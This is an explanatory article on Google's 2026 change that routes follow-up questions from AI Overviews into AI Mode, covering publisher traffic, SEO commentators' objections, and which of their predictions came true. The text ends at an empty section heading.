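# How publishers and search marketers reacted when Google sent AI Overview follow-up questions into AI Mode

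## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and why do publishers need clicks from Google?

On 27 January 2026 Google changed its search page on phones so that a follow-up question typed under an AI-written summary opens AI Mode, its separate conversational search. Google said in its announcement, *Just ask anything*, that people in its tests preferred a search that flows into a conversation. Barry Schwartz, who founded the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, began his headline the next morning with "Bad News" because he and many publishers expected the change to send fewer visitors to websites.

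### AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a short summary, written by Google's Gemini language models, that appears on some search results pages with links to web pages it draws on (source links). According to TechTarget, it usually appears below any paid listings and above the ordinary results. Searchers can expand it to see more text and images. It combines material from several web pages, unlike Google's older featured snippet, which shows a passage from one page.

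Google's ranking systems first fetch relevant pages for the summary from the index, Google's stored record of the web, and the model then writes an answer from their text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google's guide for website owners sets few conditions for a source link: the page must be in the index, Google must be allowed to show a snippet of it (the line or two of text under an ordinary link), and the owner must not have opted the site out of AI features, an option available only since 2026.

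Google shows an AI Overview when its systems determine that a summary would add something to the ordinary results, which often isn't the case, according to its page *AI features and your website*. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the company tries not to show the summaries for highly sensitive subjects and that they may not appear for breaking news. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Semrush count that found them on 13.14 percent of results pages, and notes that the share has since risen, though unevenly across subjects. Rijo also reports that more than two billion people use the feature each month. Searchers can't turn the summaries off, but they can choose the "Web" filter after each search to see only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

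The source links appear in or beside the summary, but a searcher may not see them all at once. On the day AI Overviews launched in the United States, Schwartz asked Google on Search Engine Roundtable whether a link hidden behind the "more" button would count as having appeared.

### AI Mode

AI Mode is a full-screen conversation. Searchers open it through a tab on the results page, through the Google app or at its own web address. They type a question into a bar marked "Ask anything" and get a long answer with links. The bar stays near the bottom of the screen for follow-up questions, which AI Mode answers in the context of the earlier ones. In Google's example, someone who has asked it to compare cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" and the answer will still be about cats and dogs.

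AI Mode builds its answers with a technique that Google calls query fan-out. The model breaks a question into subtopics, searches for them all at the same time and combines the results. In Google's example, a searcher wants to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system might run one search on weedkillers, another on removing weeds without chemicals and a third on preventing them, though the searcher typed none of these. AI Overviews may use the technique too.

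With fan-out, a publisher's page about chemical-free weeding can now supply part of an answer to a question that never mentioned chemicals, and Google presents this as a new chance for people to discover the page. But a person working through the same problem by hand would have run several searches and looked at a list of links each time. AI Mode does that browsing for them and returns a single text.

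An ordinary results page shows little more than a headline and a snippet for each site, so most people with a real question have to open a site. AI Mode gives the answer first, with links to support it. If Google's systems have low confidence in an answer, AI Mode shows a set of links instead. But Hema Budaraju (2025), a Google vice president for search products, wrote in *Google Search* that the company aims to give an AI answer as often as it can.

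Accounts differ on how many links AI Mode shows. Google describes a wider and more diverse set than a classic search offers, while Engadget's *Google Search's AI Mode is rolling out in the UK* describes fewer links to other pages. This may be partly because they are counting different things, since a system can consult many pages but show the reader only a few. Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews use different models and will probably show different links for the same query, so a site linked in an AI Overview may not be linked in the AI Mode conversation that follows.

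### The exchange of content for traffic

Publishers let Google copy and index their pages without charge, and Google sends them readers. Publishers earn money from those readers by showing advertisements or selling subscriptions. According to Fortune (2025), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that Google had in this way been a "great patron" to the internet.

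The courts are now considering whether Google owes publishers this traffic. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, becoming the first major US publisher to take it to court over AI search, according to Axios' *Penske Media sues Google over AI summaries* (2025). Penske says in its court papers that publishers opened their pages to Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, in exchange for visitors and revenue, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*. Google answered that publishers can block indexing altogether and that it doesn't guarantee referral traffic to the sites it indexes, LexisNexis reported.

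Most publishers gain little from being free to leave Google. Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches in the UK, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). A newspaper that blocks Google's crawler disappears from nearly all of the country's searches, and no other search engine is big enough to make up the loss.

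### Impressions, clicks and zero-click searches

Publishers track this traffic in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. Google counts an impression each time a link to the site appears in front of a searcher, and a click each time the searcher follows a link to a page outside Google. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions.

Suppose a gardening site's page on lawn weeds appears in Google's search results 1,000 times in a month and gets 50 clicks, a click-through rate of 5 percent. Google then begins to show an AI answer above the link, and the rate falls to 3 percent. The page still gets 1,000 impressions, but only 30 clicks. With that drop of two percentage points, the page loses 40 percent of its readers from Google and roughly the same share of the advertising income they brought.

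More searching could make up for a lower click-through rate, but it would have to grow a lot to offset even a fall that looks small. At 3 percent, the gardening page would need about 1,667 impressions to win back its 50 visitors. Elizabeth Reid (2025), then the head of Google Search, reported in *AI in Search* that AI Overviews had increased the use of Google by over 10 percent in the United States and India for the kinds of query that show them. She based this on an experiment that compared people who saw the summaries with people who did not. If the page's impressions grew by the same 10 percent, to 1,100, it would get 33 clicks.

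Google counts an impression for an ordinary result whenever the link is on the current page of results, even if the searcher never scrolls down to it. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, it counts one for a link in an AI Overview only if the searcher scrolls or expands the link into view.

A zero-click search is one that ends without a click to any outside website. This is a different measure from the click-through rate. In the first month of the example, 950 impressions brought the gardening site no visit, but some of those searchers will have clicked on a competitor, so their searches were not zero-click. An AI answer that satisfies the searcher adds to the number of zero-click searches.

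Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of making a site appear in search results and draw clicks there. Google maintains that the same work still counts in AI search because the AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems. SEO may well still help a site appear in AI search, but publishers earn money from visits, which an appearance may no longer bring.

### From 2023 to the eve of the change

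Google first offered AI summaries in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience. On 14 May 2024 it renamed them AI Overviews and began showing them to everyone in the United States. The UK followed that summer. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024) promised that Google would keep "sending valuable traffic to publishers and creators". She wrote that a link in an AI Overview got more clicks than the same page would have got as a traditional listing for that query, but gave no figures. The trade site Search Engine Land noted at the time that Google would not report impressions and clicks for these links separately in Search Console, so publishers could not check the claim against their own pages.

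AI Mode began in March 2025, again as an experiment. On 20 May 2025, Google announced it for all US users, with no sign-up, though Search Engine Land's *Google releases AI Mode in the UK* dates the start of the US rollout to mid-June. The UK launch followed on 28 July. In her May announcement, Reid said Google would move many AI Mode features into its core search as feedback came in, so publishers had some warning that AI Mode would not stay confined to its own tab.

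In May 2025, six publishing executives told *Media Briefing*, from the media business publication Digiday, that AI Mode would reduce their visits from Google. Tom Critchlow of Raptive, a company that works with independent sites, told Digiday he expected people to search more and click less. In Raptive's tests, AI Mode had produced full recipes from food bloggers' sites without clear links to them. One executive estimated that AI Overviews had reduced visits by between 1.5 and 4 percent, which was "not catastrophic at this point", but these publishers were worried about AI Mode becoming widespread.

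Two further grievances came up again when AI Mode launched in the UK, as *Google AI Mode goes live in the UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reported in the journalism trade title Press Gazette. Publishers could not tell which of their visits from Google came through AI answers. They also could not keep their articles out of the answers without giving up the snippets under their ordinary links, which would make those links less attractive. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents large UK news publishers, called it a "lose-lose".

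Google's Budaraju responded by pointing to "prominent links" in AI Mode, and wrote that people who click from a page with an AI Overview tend to spend longer on the site they reach. Carly Steven, then in charge of SEO at the Daily Mail, had concluded the opposite after looking at an AI Mode answer about a missing British teenager: "I don't think anyone is going to be clicking on those links." This was one editor's judgement of a test version. Her larger warning was that Google traffic would be in trouble if AI Mode became the default experience. By October 2025 AI Mode had reached more than 200 countries and territories, but in most cases people still had to choose it.

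### The search-marketing press

A few specialist publications tend to be the first to report changes like the one in January 2026. Their readers work in SEO and search advertising for publishers, shops or the agencies that advise them. A fall in clicks directly threatens these readers' work, and the publications have commercial interests of their own.

Search Engine Roundtable is largely the work of Barry Schwartz, who has written more than 39,000 articles for it. He also runs a web development firm, RustyBrick, and is News Editor of Search Engine Land, so reports on the two sites are not always independent. *Barry Schwartz's Disclosures & Disclaimers*, last updated in June 2024, lists token shares in Google, a little Semrush stock and a small stake in Third Door Media, which publishes Search Engine Land and sells the advertising on both sites. He also sells sponsorship in his videos and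 hourly consulting. RustyBrick does not offer SEO services, which he says he decided in order to stay unbiased. None of this gives him an obvious reason to misreport what a button does, and anyone with a phone can check. His traffic forecasts are harder to test, and he makes them while running a site that carries advertising.

Search Engine Land, founded in 2006, promises to "advocate for marketers". Semrush, which sells software that helps companies get noticed in search, bought the site's publisher, Third Door Media, in October 2024 (Semrush, 2024). Some of the training material on Search Engine Land comes from Semrush and may promote its products, according to a disclosure on the sister site MarTech. The software company Adobe then bought Semrush for about $1.9 billion, completing the purchase in April 2026. In Adobe's announcement, an executive warned that marketers who do not adapt to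 AI search will "find themselves invisible tomorrow" (Adobe, 2026). Search Engine Land's owner therefore profits when marketers worry about AI answers, provided they still believe that better optimisation will help. This is a reason to read both the site's more alarming coverage and its more reassuring advice with some care.

Search Engine Journal, the third of these publications, belongs to a smaller company, Alpha Brand Media, and reports more than 710,000 visitors a month. After the Semrush deal, Alpha Brand Media's chief executive, Jenise Uehara, asked in an open letter in Search Engine Journal (2024) whether Search Engine Land, a competitor, would go on publishing views its new owner disliked. Alpha Brand Media has no outside investors, but it sells sponsorships in Search Engine Journal to businesses that want to reach people who decide how to spend marketing budgets.

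## What did Google change, and how does the new route into AI Mode work?

On a phone, an AI Overview usually appears cut short, with a "Show more" button near the bottom. Until January 2026, the button expanded the summary. Now it opens a separate screen with a box for follow-up questions.

### One search, before and after

Suppose that in the summer of 2025 someone searches on a phone for how to get rid of lawn weeds. Google shows a few lines of AI-written advice above the ordinary results. The searcher taps "Show more" and the summary expands in place. The tap loads more text and a row of source links, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Test* (2025). The ordinary results move down, but the searcher can still scroll to them on the same page. The summary ends with a shortcut, "Dive deeper in AI Mode", according to Li's 9to5Google article *Google Search adding seamless transition from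 AI Overviews to AI Mode*.

The searcher then wonders whether the weedkiller in the summary is safe for dogs. They can type a new search at the top of the page, but they would have to mention the weedkiller again, and Google would give them a new page of results. Or they can scroll to the end of the summary, tap the shortcut and ask AI Mode.

After 27 January 2026, the same search starts the same way, but tapping "Show more" now opens a new screen (the overlay) over the results page. The overlay contains the full AI Overview and a text box marked "Ask anything". To return to the ordinary results, the searcher has to tap a small X at the top right, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026). Google's help page also describes pressing and holding at either side of the screen and swiping inward. Both methods lead back to the results page, which still includes the AI Overview.

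If the searcher types "Is it safe for dogs?" into the box instead, AI Mode opens with an answer rather than an ordinary page of results, even though the box looks like a search box. In this hand-off, Google passes the original search to AI Mode along with the new question.

The new design saves effort for people who want to ask a follow-up question, since they no longer need to find the shortcut or repeat themselves. But people who only want to finish the summary and then look through the ordinary results now have to close a screen first.

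### Does "Show more" open AI Mode?

Reports of the launch disagree about which step opens AI Mode. Li, in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer*, wrote that tapping "Show more" takes people to "AI Mode's chat interface". On the same day, Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview summaries now let you ask follow-up questions on mobile* said that the tap brings up the full overview and the text box, and that entering a question there starts AI Mode. Thurrott's *Google’s AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions* also says the follow-up question, not the button, starts AI Mode.

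The two-step account is almost certainly right, because it matches Google's instructions, in which "Show more" opens a "detailed view" of the AI Overview and typing a follow-up question starts the conversation in AI Mode. Android Authority tried the button again on a phone in August 2026 and found the same order. Even Schwartz, who strongly disliked the change, wrote in his launch report that it was the follow-up question that took people into AI Mode.

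The confusion is understandable. In the first version Google tested, "Show more" did jump straight into AI Mode. The overlay Google eventually launched also looks much like AI Mode, since it covers the results and has the same "Ask anything" bar. Someone who taps the button could reasonably think they were already in AI Mode.

A searcher who taps "Show more" is still reading the AI Overview that Google wrote for their first search, whereas AI Mode would write a new answer. If they read to the end and close the overlay, they have not used AI Mode, so counting every tap on the button as a visit to AI Mode would give too high a number. But the overlay covers the ordinary results after that one tap, whether or not the searcher goes on to type anything, so the distinction is less reassuring for the sites listed there.

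### From the first test to the launch

Users first spotted the test over the first weekend of October 2025, when an X user posted a video of the button opening AI Mode. Tapping it skipped the rest of the summary and its carousel of citations. Schwartz reported the test on 6 October but could not reproduce it, which is common when Google tries out a design on a fraction of its users. He wrote in *Google tests pushing searchers from AI Overviews with follow up questions* that Google repeated the test several times that autumn.

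Google announced the test on 1 December, when Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, wrote on X that the company was trying "a new way to seamlessly go deeper in AI Mode" on phones around the world. He called the AI Overview a "helpful starting point" for further questions. By then the design had apparently changed. PPC Land (2025) described a full summary that opened after a tap on "Show more", with "Ask Anything" at the bottom, so the searcher no longer skipped the summary. Schwartz and Li, however, both wrote that the button itself led into AI Mode. Google may have been testing more than one version, or Schwartz and Li may have mistaken the new screen for AI Mode.

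The test was worldwide, but not everyone had the new button. Li could not find it on any of the accounts he checked, and Google did not disclose what share of phone users were in the test. The button appeared again on 26 January, the day before the launch, for a searcher named Michael Jarrett.

On 27 January, Google announced that people could now take follow-up questions into AI Mode "directly from AI Overviews on mobile, globally". It also made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. Google had been using Gemini 3 in the summaries since November, but only for the most difficult questions, which a program called a router selected, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*.

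Google made both changes on the same day, which makes their effects hard for outsiders to separate. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the launch can't show whether a site's clicks fell in February because the new button kept people away or because Gemini 3's summaries gave them less reason to visit.

The hand-off works only in places and languages where Google offers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so "globally" did not mean every country. In June 2026, Google's list of countries with AI Overviews included Germany, Italy and Spain, but not France.

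### The move to desktop

The January launch did not change AI Overviews on computers, which kept their existing "Dive deeper in AI Mode" button near the bottom. In early April, Brodie Clark, who had also recorded the October test, clicked "Show more" on a computer and was taken to what Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP* (2026) called an "AI Mode-like environment". He could still scroll down to the full search results, whereas on a phone he would have had to close the overlay to reach them.

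Later that month Google tried labeling the button "Enter AI Mode", but did not keep the label. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Enter AI Mode Button For AI Overviews* (2026) welcomed it as a more honest description of what the button did. The label would suit a button that goes straight to AI Mode, as in the October test, but it would mislead people on the design Google launched on phones, where tapping the button opens the rest of the AI Overview.

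On 19 May, at its annual I/O conference, Google extended the hand-off to computers. Google's *A new era for AI Search* described it as "live today across desktop and mobile, worldwide". Stein also announced it on X that day, in a post reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). In late June, Google's outdated help page still described the hand-off as a feature for phones, but by August Android Authority was describing an "Ask anything" box that appeared on computers after a click on "Show more".

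Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode on the day of the conference, so follow-up questions now went to a newer model than the one used at the January launch. Google also began to roll out a larger search box that accepts images, files and videos as well as text. The box has its own AI Mode button, so searchers can now enter AI Mode before seeing any results or after reading an AI Overview.

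### Is AI Mode now the default?

Some coverage of the May conference suggested that Google would soon remove its ordinary results. TechCrunch reported that "Google Search as you know it is over". A Google spokesperson responded that the links were staying and that people "have to choose to navigate to AI Mode", according to Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026).

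Google gave Press Gazette a fuller statement a few days later. A spokesperson said that AI Mode "is not the default experience in Search" (Brooker, 2026, *What Google's expanded AI features mean for publishers*). An ordinary text search would still return the results page, with web links as well as any AI answer, and users who saw an AI Overview could choose to ask follow-up questions in AI Mode.

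In June, Chrome Canary, an experimental version of Google's browser, caused further alarm when it gained a setting that sent searches from the address bar straight to AI Mode. Rajan Patel, a Google vice president for search engineering, replied on X that this was an error and that Google did not plan to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

Google's statements accurately describe how a search begins. Someone who types a query and presses enter gets a results page, and nobody reaches AI Mode from an AI Overview without asking for something more. But on a phone, a person who taps "Show more" may only want to read the rest of a paragraph. Google still shows them the "Ask anything" box and covers the other results while they read, though they choose whether to type a question.

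The statements also left Google free to change the results page itself, which it did three months later.

### Summaries that expand without a tap

On 27 August Chris Long, co-founder of the SEO agency Nectiv, posted on X about a search for "algorithmic". The AI Overview had opened at full length without a click, with the "Ask anything" box already showing. Google confirmed the next day that AI Overviews "may dynamically expand" on topics where its systems determine this is most useful.

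The change seems to have begun on desktop. In *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026), Android Authority tested it there on 31 August and got an expanded summary for every term it asked Google to define. Many of the summaries filled the browser window. The same searches on a phone still produced a short summary, and the question box appeared only after a tap. On the same day, Schoon's *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (2026) described automatic expansion as widely applied, though only to some searches.

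Google cancels the expansion if the searcher has already begun to scroll, because a summary that grew while they were reading below it would make them lose their place. So for the same search, someone who pauses at the top gets the full summary with the question box, while someone who scrolls straight to the ordinary results keeps the short version.

Google confirmed that some AI Overviews expand. The searcher sees a longer summary and an empty text box, and stays on the results page unless they use the box. The "Show more" button is missing only where the summary has already opened in full. In *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026), Schwartz wrote inaccurately that Google had confirmed it was pushing searchers into AI Mode by default. He described the change more accurately as "an AI Mode type of experience within the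 main Google Search interface" in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (2026), which Search Engine Land published the same day.

Still, his headline was right about the direction of the change. Google now shows some people the way into AI Mode before they have asked to read more, and the ordinary results start much further down the page. Desktop searchers can still scroll past the expanded summary to those results, so it restricts them less than the phone overlay does.

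### Changes since September

In September, Google tested a "Loading..." button in place of "Show more" on AI Overviews. Schwartz reported in *Google Testing Replacing Show More Button On AI Overviews With Loading* (2026) that he tried to reproduce the test but got the usual button. On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

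On 11 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that Google was now automatically expanding AI Overviews for all searches that ask for a definition. When he searched for "define expandable", the AI Overview filled his screen. Glenn Gabe, the SEO consultant who first noticed the change, thought it might be very new because he had saved recent pages where such summaries were still short or absent.

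Android Authority had already found expanded definitions on desktop in August, so the November change was probably not a new design. Google may have shown it to only some people during those ten weeks, or withdrawn it for a while. Schwartz did not say whether it now appeared on phones too.

The latest variation takes people into AI Mode with one click, without typing. On 3 December Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*, described a row of clickable, ready-made follow-up searches inside an AI Overview. The examples, "Popular styles" and "Metric vs standard", came from a search with commercial results. Schwartz could bring up the carousel only after many tries, and he thought it was rare but probably not new.

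## Who objected, and what did they say?

Most of the people who publicly objected in January 2026 worked in SEO or marketing. They warned that sending follow-up questions into AI Mode would hurt publishers, but publishers said little about it. When Google extended the feature to computers in May, SEO specialists disagreed about how much harm it would do.

### Barry Schwartz's objections

Schwartz published his "Bad News" article on Search Engine Roundtable on 28 January, the morning after the launch. The article is a few paragraphs long and makes three claims.

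The first is Schwartz's forecast that the change would "no doubt" mean fewer clicks for websites and more traffic for AI Mode. He gave no figures, and could hardly have had any after one night. He also didn't say how big a fall he expected, so the forecast would be correct whether websites lost one click in a hundred or one in three. AI Mode could also gain traffic without websites losing any, if people used the new box to ask things they would not otherwise have searched for.

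Schwartz then objected to the overlay, which he called "really not good for content creators and publishers". The harm to them depends on how many people used to read the whole summary and then scroll down to the results, but he did not discuss that.

His third claim, about Google's priorities, was sarcastic. He said Google had tested the design and reported that searchers liked it, "so who cares about the impact to content creators and the web ecosystem". Google's announcement partly supports him. In it, Google justified the change entirely by what searchers prefer and offered websites only a promise of "prominent links to continue exploring". But a launch post is partly marketing, and Google may have considered the effect on websites without mentioning it there.

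Elizabeth Reid of Google later effectively answered this in a November interview, saying that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web", as Schwartz reported in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (2026). If she is right, Google can't please searchers without sending them to websites, and its interests conflict less with publishers' than Schwartz suggested. But she also said that AI can easily replace some websites and not others. Searchers may be happy with an answer that replaces a website, at least until nobody is left to write the pages that such answers draw on, and a test of what searchers prefer today wouldn't detect that loss.

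Schwartz had also objected to Google's earlier tests, though more mildly at first. In October 2025 he wrote on Search Engine Roundtable that the new button was "obviously not great for publishers", because it skipped the rest of the summary and its citations. But he was "not sure" that he liked it, and added that Google is always testing. In December he wrote on Search Engine Land that the test would "likely" mean fewer clicks, since the large "Show more" button would no longer load more sources. By 28 January he had replaced "likely" with "no doubt". Two days later, a recap on Search Engine Roundtable (2026) promoted his weekly video under a title that included "AI Overviews To Send Less Traffic".

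He cited no new evidence about clicks in those four months, but the design had changed, partly in publishers' favour. The version Google launched shows the whole AI Overview after the tap, so the reason he gave in October no longer applied, although the overlay gave him a new one. He had good grounds to worry more once a test had become a worldwide launch, because any loss would now affect far more searches, but the launch did not make a loss more certain.

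Schwartz's "Bad News" article also highlighted a different kind of complaint, from Michael Jarrett, who had been confused by the new screen on 26 January. Although one user's confusion is weak evidence, trade reporters also disagreed about what the button did, so Jarrett was probably not alone. Google would also find his complaint harder to dismiss as publishers' self-interest, because it had defended the design as better for searchers.

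### Other commentators

Aleyda Solis, an SEO consultant, writes a weekly newsletter that had more than 41,000 readers at the time. In SEOFOMO's *The Latest in SEO & AI Search* (2026), published on 1 February, she introduced the news with "I guess we can expect even less traffic from AIO's [AI Overviews] now" and linked to an article by Schwartz. She shared his expectation but gave no reasons or evidence of her own.

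In the same issue of SEOFOMO, Solis described an AI search design she preferred. Yahoo had just launched Scout, an AI search service built mainly on Anthropic's model Claude, and she thought it had the best interface of any she had compared. Its answers included links from the first paragraph onward, and most had a highlighted "Read More" button that led to the most relevant source. She hoped that designers at Google and OpenAI would "take note". So she objected to Google's design rather than to AI answers as such, and thought a company could build them in a way that sent people to websites.

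EMARKETER, a market research company, made the fullest argument about the launch. In *Google expands AI Overviews, deepening zero-click search behavior*, it argued that "zero-click queries may turn into zero-click sessions". Suppose again that someone wants to know how to get rid of lawn weeds, then whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs, and then when to sow new grass. If they run three ordinary searches, they see three pages of results, and a gardening site has three chances of a visit. Even if the AI Overview answers the first question completely, the site might still get a click from the second or third.

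Once searchers move from an AI Overview into AI Mode, they can ask follow-up questions there without seeing another results page. EMARKETER said this leaves fewer "escape hatches" to the open web. It also suggested that people might feel fully informed by an answer that combines several publishers' work, and so lose interest in reading further.

EMARKETER's argument explains better than Schwartz's article how a small change to a button could lose websites more than one click. But it depends on two things EMARKETER did not show: that people click less often in AI Mode than on the results pages they would otherwise have seen, and that their follow-up questions replace searches they would have made. If someone would never have typed out a new search about dogs and weedkiller, the gardening site loses nothing when they ask AI Mode. EMARKETER did say "may" and "could" throughout, which suits the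 evidence better than "no doubt". The one figure it cited, from the marketing agency NP Digital, describes marketers' plans rather than searchers' behavior: 64.6 percent of US marketers were planning, or at least exploring, how to appear in AI Overviews.

EMARKETER was also writing for brands, which have less to lose than publishers. It advised them to focus on moments when people still need to click, such as checking a price or making a booking, and to offer exclusive material that a summary can't fully replace. It added that becoming a trusted source for AI answers might matter more to brands than visits. That could well be true for a lawnmower maker, since someone who reads its name in an AI answer may later buy a mower in a shop, but a gardening magazine that depends on visits has no similar way to make up for losing them.

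### Did publishers object?

Statements by publishers about the new button are hard to find. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for US publishers, issued a statement about Google that same week, but it was about Google's promise to explore an opt-out control. Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's chief executive, welcomed the promise as a sign that Google was "finally starting to listen to publishers".

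When Google announced AI Mode for all US users in May 2025, the News/Media Alliance complained that it would answer people without the links in an ordinary search, and so deprive publishers of traffic and revenue. Coffey called links "the last redeeming quality of search" and said that Google was now taking content and giving nothing back, which she described as "the definition of theft". She wanted the remedies in the US Department of Justice's case against Google to address this. The Alliance would surely dislike a button that leads more people into AI Mode, but its complaint doesn't show how much the button mattered to its members compared with AI Overviews, which had been taking clicks from them for well over a year.

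Publishers may have kept quiet for two reasons, though both are guesses. The UK's competition regulator had just proposed rules for Google's search business, and an opt-out control would matter much more to publishers than the design of one button. They also couldn't see how the button affected their traffic.

When Schwartz wrote that the change was bad for publishers, he was giving an SEO specialist's opinion on their behalf. Their own view was probably similar, since the publishing executives who spoke to Digiday in 2025 expected AI Mode to reduce visits to their sites. But SEO specialists also have their own work to protect. The lack of direct comment from publishers continued after January. In May, Brooker reported for Press Gazette on what Google's latest changes meant for publishers. Of the four people she quoted criticising or defending the changes, all but Google's spokesperson worked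 in SEO.

### The disagreement in May

Brooker's article came out a week after Google's May conference, which covered much more than the hand-off. Google also announced AI agents, programs that keep working on a task, such as tracking a product, and notify the user when something changes. Some of the comments Brooker collected are about the announcements as a whole, so not all of them can count as opinions about follow-up questions.

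Lily Ray, who founded the search consultancy Algorythmic, wrote on LinkedIn that many businesses could "breathe a small sigh of relief" because AI Mode had not become the default. But she expected the new features to keep cutting into visits from unpaid results "across the board", according to Brooker, because Google was offering more of what people need on its own pages. She thought more personalised results might still bring retailers and local businesses visitors who were readier to buy. That could make up for some of a shop's lost visits, but it would help a news site much less.

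Jibon Kumar Jith, SEO manager at Rooy SEO, replied to Ray's post that "the real trap" was the follow-up question. He argued that Google would keep its traditional results page for the first search, then "aggressively lock users into a zero-click loop" as soon as they asked for clarification. EMARKETER made a similar argument in much milder words. Jith was right that keeping the results page doesn't help websites when users ask a second question, because AI Mode answers it. But "lock" is an exaggeration, since AI Mode shows source links and anyone can leave it and run an ordinary search.

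Steve Wilson-Beales, an SEO and content strategy consultant, thought much of the damage had already happened. He told Press Gazette that AI answers had arguably already taken the broad, popular searches people make when they start researching a subject. He called the announcement "one more nail in the coffin" for publishers that still depended on those searches. He doubted that many people would use the new agents at first, but thought they showed where Google was heading. He expected publishers that relied too heavily on any one platform to suffer most.

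Barry Adams, a consultant who specialises in SEO for news publishers, was the least worried. He told Brooker that the update shouldn't have "a major additional impact on publishers". He said moving people from AI Overviews to AI Mode would cause "maybe a little bit more traffic loss", but Google had already been doing this to some extent, and AI Overviews had already done most of the harm. He thought publishers should stop producing articles that an AI Overview could replace, at least as a way to get traffic.

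He also doubted that many people would take to the more advanced kinds of search. He said people search on impulse and don't plan ahead. That is a good reason to doubt that millions of people will set up agents to watch the news for them, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will ask follow-up questions. Typing "Is it safe for dogs?" into a box directly below an answer takes no planning, and impulsive searchers may be the most likely to do it.

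Adams's case for news is stronger. He expected Google to keep showing ordinary results for news searches, such as its Top Stories boxes, and he called breaking news "relatively safe" because human reporters have to report an event before AI can summarise it. This is consistent with Google's statement that AI Overviews may not appear for breaking news. But the protection lasts only while a story is new because, as Adams pointed out, AI can summarise the coverage once several outlets have reported it. The protection never applied to a newspaper's explainers and advice pages.

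Adams and the others disagreed less than their tones suggest. Adams and Wilson-Beales both thought that AI answers had already taken most of the traffic from easily summarised pages. Ray was talking about businesses of every kind, and Adams mainly about news. The main disagreement was between Adams and Jith, over what happens after the first answer, and neither gave any numbers. Adams is right that the extra loss is small if few people ask follow-up questions, or if those who do had already stopped clicking on results. Jith is right if many people ask them and would otherwise have searched again and visited a site.

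Google's reply to Press Gazette did not settle this either. A spokesperson said that the company continues "to send billions of clicks to the web every day" and is still improving how it displays links and helps people "build their audiences". That figure doesn't show whether clicks are rising or falling, since a company that sends billions of them could lose a fifth and still send billions. The spokesperson also said that AI Mode was not the default, which addressed Ray's main worry but not Jith's, because he had assumed from the start that the first search would still bring up the usual page.

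Brooker also reported that Google had told the UK regulator in April that there was "no realistic prospect of harm to publishers" from training and fine-tuning its search AI models. That claim concerns how Google builds its models, so it doesn't address objections to the hand-off from people like Jith, which are about where people go after they read an answer.

### The reaction to automatic expansion

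Reactions sharpened again in late August, when some AI Overviews began to open at full length without a tap. Chris Long, who spotted the change, opened his X post with "Holy moly SEOs" and wrote that this was how Google continued to "push AI Mode as the default search experience". On Search Engine Roundtable, Schwartz repeated his January verdict almost word for word, "not good for publishers, not good at all", and added that "we all expected this to happen".

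Glenn Gabe warned that the expansion could "clearly cause big problems" for sites in the ordinary results, according to a roundup on Search Engine Roundtable (2026). He posted two examples from the subjects that SEO specialists call YMYL ("your money or your life"), which can affect a person's health, finances or safety. The answers were too long to fit in his screenshots. His objection is simpler than the one about follow-up questions, because a site could lose clicks even if nobody typed anything into the new box.

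The criticism had spread beyond search marketers. A writer for Android Authority, which covers phones for a general readership, described the question box as an invitation to stay inside Google's ecosystem instead of scrolling down to the websites that supplied the information.

Google again said its research supported the design. In a statement to Search Engine Roundtable, it said people found Search more helpful with the expanded summaries and would "engage deeper in follow-up exploration". Google presented this as a benefit, but publishers could read it as confirming their fears, since that exploration takes place in AI Mode.

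### Which predictions about Google came true?

In January most commentators predicted what would happen to websites' traffic and said little about what Google would do next. Tom Critchlow of Raptive had already made the best forecast of Google's plans. On 5 November 2025 he predicted that Google would "do something radical early next year" that looked like a merger of AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to PPC Land (2026). Less than three months later, Google began sending follow-up questions from AI Overviews into AI Mode. This is close to what Critchlow described, although the two remain separate products.

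Schwartz was also right in December when he wrote that Google's official announcement of the test made a full launch more likely. The launch came eight weeks later. PPC Land noted that day that Google hadn't said whether the feature would come to computers, but that AI Mode features usually reached phones first. The extension to computers in May fitted that pattern.

Schwartz's August remark that everyone had expected the automatic expansion is harder to believe. His January article warned about the overlay and lost clicks, but it didn't predict that Google would open summaries without a tap. He may well have expected it privately, since Google had been making AI Mode easier to reach for months.

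The boldest prediction, that AI Mode will become the default, had not come true by early December 2026, when an ordinary search still brought up a results page. Ray, who made the prediction in May, said Google would switch once it could earn as much from advertising in AI Mode as from ordinary search. Google has been working on that. By the end of August it was showing shopping advertisements among AI Mode's answers, singly and in a carousel, and Schwartz remarked on Search Engine Roundtable that there were "a lot of ads in AI Mode".

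## Does the overlay hide sources?

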